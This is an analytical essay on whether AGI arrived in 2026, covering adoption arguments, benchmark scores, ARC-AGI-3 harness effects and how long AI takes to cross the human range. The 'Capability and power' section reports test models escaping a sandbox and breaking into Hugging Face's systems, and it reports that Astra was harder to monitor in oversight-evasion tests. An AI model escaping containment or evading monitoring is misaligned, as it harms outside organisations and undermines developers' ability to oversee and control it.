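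To show why people wouldn't be sure, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfected version of o3 that could find any fact on the internet and download and run any program. Language models play mediocre chess, but this one could play at a superhuman level by downloading a chess engine. It would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn from experience without retraining, so if one user taught it to use new software, the next user would have to teach it again. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it would still fail badly at many real tasks.

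The atomic bomb is a very high standard for a milestone. For years, the Wright brothers' first flight changed almost nothing about how people travelled, yet most people would call it a milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor use a stricter definition, in which reaching a milestone should give businesses or governments a reason to act. Their argument therefore applies mainly to people who want to use the arrival of human-level AI to trigger a plan, and historians could still look back and pick a date for when it arrived.

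### How long adoption takes

Electricity shows why a technology can work well for decades before it has much effect. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. A typical factory ran all its machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the whole building around the work, which was expensive.

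Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI while companies develop usable products, train their staff and reorganise, and while governments settle the law. Meanwhile, workers will move to tasks that AI hasn't taken over. So even AI that could outperform people at most of today's paid work needn't cause sudden mass unemployment.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, doesn't predict that AI's effects will be small. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, but it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. At a steady 3%, an economy more than quadruples in 50 years.

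The argument also does not depend on AI improving slowly. Some readers moved towards this view because GPT-5 disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned them that they may not have understood it. The rapid progress since then therefore does not by itself refute the argument.

They apply the same reasoning to the race between the United States and China. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they expect knowledge of how to build models to keep spreading quickly. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of a few months matters little, and the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one that reaches AGI first.

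All of this extrapolates from technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption. An electric motor can't redesign a factory, but an AI that matched people at everything could develop the products, train the staff and plan the reorganisation.

Better AI may already be removing some of the obstacles. Until recently, a company that wanted AI to use its software needed a programmer to write a connector for each program, and some programs didn't allow one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, can operate nearly any program the way a person does. According to 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, a Chinese summary of an interview with Brockman, OpenAI's staff had written instructions to teach its models how to do things inside the company, and some of these made Astra perform worse because it found better methods by itself.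 Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have to adapt AI to each field separately, but in this case some of that work was unnecessary.

Brockman was describing his own product, at a company that understands AI better than almost any customer does. He also accepts that firms still have to work out how to supervise these agents and track what they do. And a better model doesn't change who is legally responsible when a hospital makes a mistake.

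By one measure, AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Brockman says about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week, less than four years after its launch. Electricity didn't reach a similar share of American homes until about 1920, 38 years after Edison's power station opened. But ChatGPT was easier to adopt, since people could open a free account in a minute and didn't need to have their houses wired at great expense.

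The number of users is also a poor measure of how much AI has changed their work. Brockman says ChatGPT has a billion users, 300 million of whom ask it about health each week. But he concedes that people who use it in place of a search engine may not notice much benefit from a smarter model. Even a capable agent can need a lot of supervision. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it succeeded, but Halperin had to watch over it for three hours.

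Spending on AI is growing much faster than the economy. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, sold $89 billion of data-centre equipment in the quarter it reported in August 2026, up 117% from a year earlier (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). These sales show that the buyers expect a great deal of demand for AI, but not how many of their customers have reorganised their work around it, which was the slow part of adopting electricity.

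### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AI becomes impossible to control at some level of capability. They distinguish capability (how well an AI can do its tasks) from power (how much it can change its surroundings). They think Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, because it includes both proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials and giving people directions, which are powers that someone has to grant. People could therefore keep even a very capable AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to do this, and want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary.

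An incident disclosed in July 2026 makes the distinction between capability and power look less secure. OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes the worries this caused. OpenAI had not given the models the power to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had designed the sandbox badly, and Brockman admits that it had flaws. But a sandbox that holds a weak model may not hold a stronger one, so an AI's power depends partly on its capability.

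Human oversight may also be getting harder to maintain. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and calls the decline serious. For the first time, OpenAI also gave other AI models a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

### The trouble with definitions

People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition that anyone can apply in advance has to describe the AI itself. The AI Snake Oil essay argues that no definition can both capture those effects well and be readily applied in advance.

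The definition in OpenAI's charter describes AI's effects, since it requires AI to outperform people at most paid work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI that met it would matter enormously. But whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on what people allow it to do. Society won't let AI run large medical experiments on people, so AI can't do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it becomes. A laboratory test therefore can't show whether AI meets the definition. Nobody would know until companies had tried it in most kinds of work, and by then the effects would already be visible.

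Test scores are available much sooner. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science in its question on when machines will match people. But developers can build an AI that does well on such exams without making it useful at work. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider definitions based on whether an AI thinks as people do, but set these aside because how an AI thinks is hard to observe and their interest is in its effects. They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

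That goes too far, because an imperfect test can still be informative. A driving test misses much of what makes a safe driver, but few people would abolish it. AI can also become useful at things it used to fail at. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although booking a trip is easy for a person. OpenAI's launch video for Astra showed it booking a tennis court while handling other tasks. A seller's video is poor evidence of reliability, but customers can test that themselves long before AI has spread through the whole economy.

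Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might be able to improve itself, that this could speed up progress in AI methods without limit, and that some effects might then be sudden. They doubt it will happen, because AI research also needs computing power and real-world data, and because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They still think early warning is important, but they don't think a definition of AGI would provide it, since AI could qualify as AGI while being far from improving itself, or the other way round.

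So their argument is against treating AGI as a threshold, and they leave room for at least one other threshold. On this point they are close to the people who would replace human level with a more specific threshold, such as AI that can do all AI research.

### The declarations of September 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that companies would have enormous incentives to announce AGI, and that such an announcement would have no implications for businesses, developers or policymakers. Sixteen months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra. At the launch briefing, Brockman said "I think we're there" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", but he left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.

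This was a personal opinion, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company did not officially call Astra AGI. When asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He had been even vaguer in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch, where, by 卜's account, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

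On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Eleven days earlier, when an analyst asked about AGI, Huang had said that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". His post also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* connects the declaration to his interest in selling chips.

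Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, but this doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. In March, Huang had defined AGI more concretely as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He didn't mention that definition in September, and nobody had yet seen an AI create such a company alone.

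Investors had their first chance to respond to Huang on Tuesday 8 September, after a holiday weekend. Nvidia's shares fell by 2%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose by 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the market was responding to OpenAI having the best model for the first time in about a year. If so, investors cared about Astra and ignored the label. The evidence is unclear, though, because Brockman had spoken the previous Thursday, and Friday's prices may already have reflected what he said.

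Halperin thinks real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better place to look for AGI than share prices. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula for the real rate r is

r = ρ + θg

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate, which is Halperin's rule of thumb. Investors who expected growth of 10% a year would therefore push real rates to around 10%.

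Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but much of that rise came in 2022 and 2023, when central banks were fighting inflation, and rates are still far below 10%. Halperin also says that fear of AI might drive investors into government bonds, which would push rates down. Even with that caveat, it is hard to conclude from these rates that investors expect explosive growth soon, though investors could be wrong.

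Governments had little reason to respond to the AGI label. Brockman said the US government had looked at Astra before its release and asked for no changes. Constantin reports that this review was voluntary and explicitly not an approval. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, and its powers don't depend on whether anyone calls the model AGI. Neither Roytburg nor Constantin mentions a company or government that changed its plans because of the announcement, although both wrote within a week of it.

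The prediction therefore held, at least at first, but this was an easy test, because an announcement can't change what people do if they don't believe it. Halperin told Roytburg that the models are astounding but "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the much bolder claim that real AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and the reaction to a disputed announcement is almost no evidence for or against that.

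AGI served as a slogan for the launch, but a different threshold affected the release itself. OpenAI's safety rules describe a "critical" level of cyber ability, at which AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach this level, it slowed the release to do more safety testing, then reserved the model's most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This threshold mattered only because OpenAI had decided in advance to act on it, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, but companies and governments can make the same decision about other abilities.

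### Effects that don't wait for adoption

An AI company can start using its own model as soon as it works. Its staff already know how to use AI, and it doesn't have to find customers or wait for a new law. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as in a period that ended only a year earlier, and that AI caused most of the speedup. Factories took far longer to reorganise around electric motors.

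Mathematics has also moved quickly, and for similar reasons. A proof doesn't need a factory or a customer, and a computer can check it. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, discusses what this progress implies about automating AI research. Progress in mathematics may make that look easier than it is, because AI research is also limited by computing power, one of the bottlenecks on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

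The internal model was more capable than Astra, which OpenAI used only to formalise and check the proof. So even a sincere public declaration of AGI may come when the company already has a stronger model. Anyone who wants early warning of self-improving AI would have to watch the work inside the laboratories, because product launches come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still be right about the economy. If AI research sped up tenfold, hospitals and courts would not change their procedures ten times as fast. However, their essay leaves out military AI, and an army is a single organisation that can order its members to use a new system.

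Slow adoption offers even less protection against criminals. A business that wants to use AI needs its staff, customers and regulators to accept it, but an attacker doesn't need their agreement, and the victims don't have to adopt anything. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

Defenders can use AI too, as OpenAI did when it had Astra search the company's own systems for flaws and help repair them. But every bank and hospital has to find and fix its own flaws, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new abilities to spread between countries within months and useful adoption to take decades. If they are right about both, attackers could have these models for years before most of their targets learn to use them for defense.

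## How uneven AI is in 2026

The overshoot argument depends on AI's abilities reaching human level at widely different times. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues measured how uneven AI was by testing OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on adapted versions of tests that psychologists give to people.

Their ten areas of cognition come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over a century by giving people many tests and working out which results tend to rise and fall together. To check an AI's long-term memory, a tester might ask it what happened in a film they discussed last weekend. One speed test is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A well-educated adult who had mastered all ten areas would get the full ten points in each.

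| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points between the two models. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of those points, while three areas didn't improve. The overshoot argument relies on uneven improvement like this, but two models from one company are a small sample.

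These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models. Early in 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if it ran inside software that helped it keep track of its work, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

The scale also can't show how far AI exceeds human level, because the points stop there. An AI that writes 70 times as fast as a person types gets one point for speed, the same as one that writes at a good human pace.

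### How an average can hide a zero

GPT-5's 57% hides a zero because an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ, each average is

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p makes the weak areas count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

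The ordinary average suits a definition of "human-level" as competitive with a person overall. The lowest score suits the stricter definition, which requires AI to be at least as good as a person at everything. GPT-5's lowest score was no higher than GPT-4's.

Fourati averages over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, less than half their ordinary averages. There is no obvious reason to prefer that range, so 24% is no more correct than GPT-5's ordinary average of 57%. A version of GPT-5 scored close to that 24%, at 18% or so, on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that o3 attempted, but agreement with one test could easily be luck.

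Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. So better memory could be a minor improvement or a major one, depending on how well other abilities can compensate for poor memory.

### The profile in autumn 2026

AI is strongest at mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how accurately a simple formula can predict the number of primes below a given size. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains Lean verified that it is correct.

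A person still mattered to the proof. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he saw how two ideas combined in a simpler problem and steered the work towards the right version of the real one, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But human mathematicians, including some of the best in history, had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. The Metaculus forecast for a solution was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, because many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date.

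It was not an isolated success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored much lower on some kinds of computer work than on mathematics. These are some of the scores AGI Society collected.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
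| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks done by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many academic subjects, with tools allowed | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Workplace automation | 41.4% |

AGI Society gives no human scores for comparison, so these percentages don't show how far Astra is from human level. Specialists in many fields wrote Humanity's Last Exam, and hardly anyone could answer 57% of it. Competent office workers might get nearly everything right on AutomationBench, or they might do worse than Astra.

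The scores are more useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes. Astra was nearly twice as fast but scored only seven points higher than Sol's 65.7%.

No single model has this whole profile. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an OpenAI model stronger than Astra did the work on Navier–Stokes, and the scores in the table are Astra's. AGI Society cautions that what several AI systems have done between them isn't evidence of what one of them can do.

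The weakest areas are harder to test. In early 2026, Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost everyone:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding its way around by sight, whether on a website or as the pilot of a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, for instance when running a vending machine
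- learning from more than about a week of experience
- knowing how confident to be in what it says
- physical tasks such as making a sandwich

Some of this is already out of date. Todd also observed that the best models couldn't finish Pokémon, a game that children play. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots.

Learning on the job has improved less. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, generously calls Astra AGI but also finds that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up the shared context a colleague has. Physical work is even further behind. One of the older tests on AGI Society's list, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which a language model can't attempt without a robot.

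### Why one model scored both 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November update, scored 100% in one test setup and 70.3% in another.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses its standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms. In that setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again. It could still see its past moves and short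 notes about them, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

In the other setup, the "provider adapter", the model keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises old material instead of deleting it. The original Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning was switched off, so remembering the game mattered more than reasoning about each move.

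Models from other companies show the same effect. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard setup by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but the adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because people remember their plans from one move to the next.

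The human baseline is also lower than it sounds. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says humans can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean each person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the session records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is for a different set of games, but it suggests the model may beat the average person even when it loses its earlier reasoning. On 96% of levels, the original Astra with the adapter needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI.

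Scores rose very fast even in the standard setup, without the adapter. OpenAI's best model scored 0.43% in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's best score was 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 81.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues would call the adapter a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. A model with a large working memory can hold a whole game there, so it doesn't need to store anything permanently. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to this year's competition that uses another workaround. The system writes files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code as it plays. It scored 75.56% on a single graphics processor, without training the model on the test games.

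A workaround that gets the job done is as good as the real ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping everything in working memory takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated knowledge. The games are too small to settle this. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. In early 2027, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas.

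### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues announced in *Nature* in February 2026, months before most of these results, that AGI had arrived. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, uses a common definition of AGI: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think people should judge machines the same way. By that standard, they argue, current models have already given stronger evidence of intelligence than anyone asks of a person.

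Daily Nous quotes their replies to several objections. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. Models make things up, but people have false memories too. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

The philosopher Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias to include tasks that need a body. His objection is fair, though they could resolve the inconsistency by limiting their definition to tasks done with words and pictures.

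Other critics look at how the models work. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers already know that language models produce their answers by predicting the next word, so nobody needs to assume the models are intelligent to explain what they do. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, points out that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. These are serious arguments about the nature of intelligence, but they have little bearing on the milestone, because a look-up table that could do everyone's job would put people out of work just as a mind would.

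One objection that does affect the milestone is that Chen and colleagues confuse good test results with dependable real-world performance, as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the real world, they say, models struggle with long tasks and rely on people to choose the problem and correct the answer. In one study they cite, models and people often agreed on how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently.

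In their reply, they played down AI's proofs in mathematics because some of the problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That argument has aged badly, since it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is both famous and difficult.

A reader of Daily Nous compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that leaves people unable to form new memories. The reader doesn't think such people lack general intelligence, which seems right. Someone who forgot every conversation by the next morning could be brilliant, but few employers would put them in charge of a project. Chen and colleagues may well be right that AI is intelligent, but that wouldn't mean it could replace people.

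### Bottlenecks and trivia

GPT-5 scored zero on keeping a musical beat and on drawing circles with a mouse, but few jobs depend on either skill. Drawing circles is worth one point out of 100, the same as planning. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, but a typical question was to draw up an itinerary for three European cities, which is much easier than carrying out a plan over several weeks. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test.

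The remaining weaknesses on Todd's list are mostly bottlenecks. If an AI assistant can't learn how a company works, someone has to explain it again for each task, and if it can't detect its own mistakes, someone has to check everything it does. Physical work is an even larger obstacle for the economy as a whole, since Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work makes up only a third of the economy.

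These weaknesses may also last longer than the others. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. Marcus usually takes the other side in such arguments, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he also expects the best results where a computer can check the answer, and many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A model can get feedback from a proof checker thousands of times a day, whereas a bathroom takes weeks to finish and the client may not notice until the following winter that the contractor did it badly.

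AI tends to improve first at tasks that are quick and easy to check. The last abilities to reach human level are likely to be ones that many jobs depend on, which fits the defenders' claim that the last task can matter most.

It is less clear how far apart the dates will be when AI matches people at different skills. Computers passed people at arithmetic more than 70 years ago, and AI passed the best mathematicians on a famous problem in 2026, with the Riemann proof. If in 2027 AI learned to keep up with a job over months, that would be only about a year after the proof. The pace of the ARC-AGI-3 results makes such a short gap believable, although games are much easier to practise on than jobs.

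Even if AI's weaker abilities reach human level soon, its strongest may be far beyond that level by then, because they are improving just as quickly. In early 2026, Todd still ranked AI below human experts at original research, but by November it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If AI improves as much again at mathematics by the time it can manage a bathroom renovation, it will be far better than any human mathematician.

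## How long AI takes to pass through the human range

If machines stayed near human level for several years, governments could study them, see how they affected jobs and security, and adjust their plans, but nobody could plan around a stage that lasted only a few weeks. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from single tasks, where researchers have worked out how long AI took to go from beginner level to matching the best person.

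### The record task by task

Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when a program first played at about beginner level, a rating of 800 on the Elo scale used in chess. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902. The highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 is better known, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. Counting from 1957 to 2006, AI took about 49 years to cross the human range. *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) had earlier estimated about four decades for chess and about two for backgammon.

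Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the top of the human range. They gained an average of 43 Elo points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program had a rating of 3558. If human and machine ratings are comparable, the Elo formula implies that the highest-rated person in history would score about 2% of the points against that program.

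AI Impacts has made similar estimates for other tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Best person, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Best person, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best person, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 |
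| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are shaky. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. Its end date is the year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat him. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses DeepMind's 5–0 win over a strong professional, which doesn't show that the program was better than everyone. The result also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

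The three-year estimate for photographs could be too short. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five people who tried it informally had a median error rate of 19%. The program AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012. By 2015 another program had reached 4.5%, just below the 5.1% of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories. But nobody competes at this task as people do at chess. Someone who practised it for ten years might be much better than either of those two, in which case AI would have taken longer to reach the top of the human range.

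### Where the clock starts

AI took decades or months to cross the human range in Go, depending on the starting point. Grace (2020) finds in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. They reached the top in 2017, when one version of AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the earlier one.

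Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* counts from a later starting point. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old with an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Go programs took about twenty years to get from beating a child with a head start to beating Lee, but only six months to get there from just below professional level.

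AI can take years to cross even the upper part of the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, programs that diagnose this eye disease from photographs began just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. In chess, at the average pace of the first 49 years, programs would have needed 16 years to get from professional standard, a rating of about 2200, to the best human rating.

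Where to start measuring depends on who is planning. A translator wants to know how long AI will take to get from passable to professional work, because customers will start to leave when it does. Someone worried about AI that can outwit every human expert at once may care only about the last part of the range, which is the hardest to estimate from games.

### Whether general AI would be faster

Games may be a poor guide to general AI. Yudkowsky has argued that people exaggerate the gap between an average person and Einstein because they forget how much smarter both are than a mouse. If AI took decades to get from a mouse's level to an average person's, it might reach Einstein's a day later. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex found this convincing until he saw Grace's data.

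Alexander considers several ways to reconcile the two. Human brains evolved for things like swinging through trees, so perhaps weak chess players use very little of their brain's power, which would make the range at chess unusually wide. But driving uses the abilities that evolution did provide, and by 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers. Another possibility is that human intelligence really does vary enormously. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains was almost as big as the gap between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's.

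A third explanation is that AI is far above people at parts of a task and far below them at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but copes badly with ice or an animal in the road, so its overall performance may fall in the human range. Alexander finds it odd that the average lands there so often. If this explanation is right, AI can be in the human range for decades without ever resembling a person, so a long passage through that range is compatible with the overshoot argument. Grace published both ideas within about four months.

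Grace also argued that combining many narrow skills shouldn't make the passage much faster, if each skill improves slowly and they reach human level at different times. However, Grace thought general AI could move faster if it gained as much from extra hardware as people might from larger brains. Chess programs of the time gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from a doubling of hardware. A very rough calculation from the link between brain size and intelligence suggests that people would gain about 300 from a doubling of brain size. At those rates, a chess program would need 35 to 69 doublings to go from a beginner's rating to the best person's, while a program that scaled like a brain would need seven. Grace calls the correlations behind the 300-point estimate problematic.

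A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that the best chess players are both talented and highly trained. If everyone had practised equally, the range of human skill might be much narrower. Companies now improve AI mainly by making one model better at many things, so the narrower range could be the relevant one.

### Language models since 2022

Language models offer a closer comparison because one system attempts many kinds of task. A single benchmark is a poor way to time their progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test can't tell a bad model from a terrible one, since both score zero, or a good model from an excellent one, since both score 100%. Models improve so quickly that they score between those extremes only briefly. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale.

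General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to that scale. By its estimate, the best models passed the average person in December 2022, well-educated people from other fields in February 2024, and specialists with doctorates in May 2025. If the trend continued, they would match top performers in October 2027. Going from the average person to top performers would then take nearly five years, half of it after passing the specialists.

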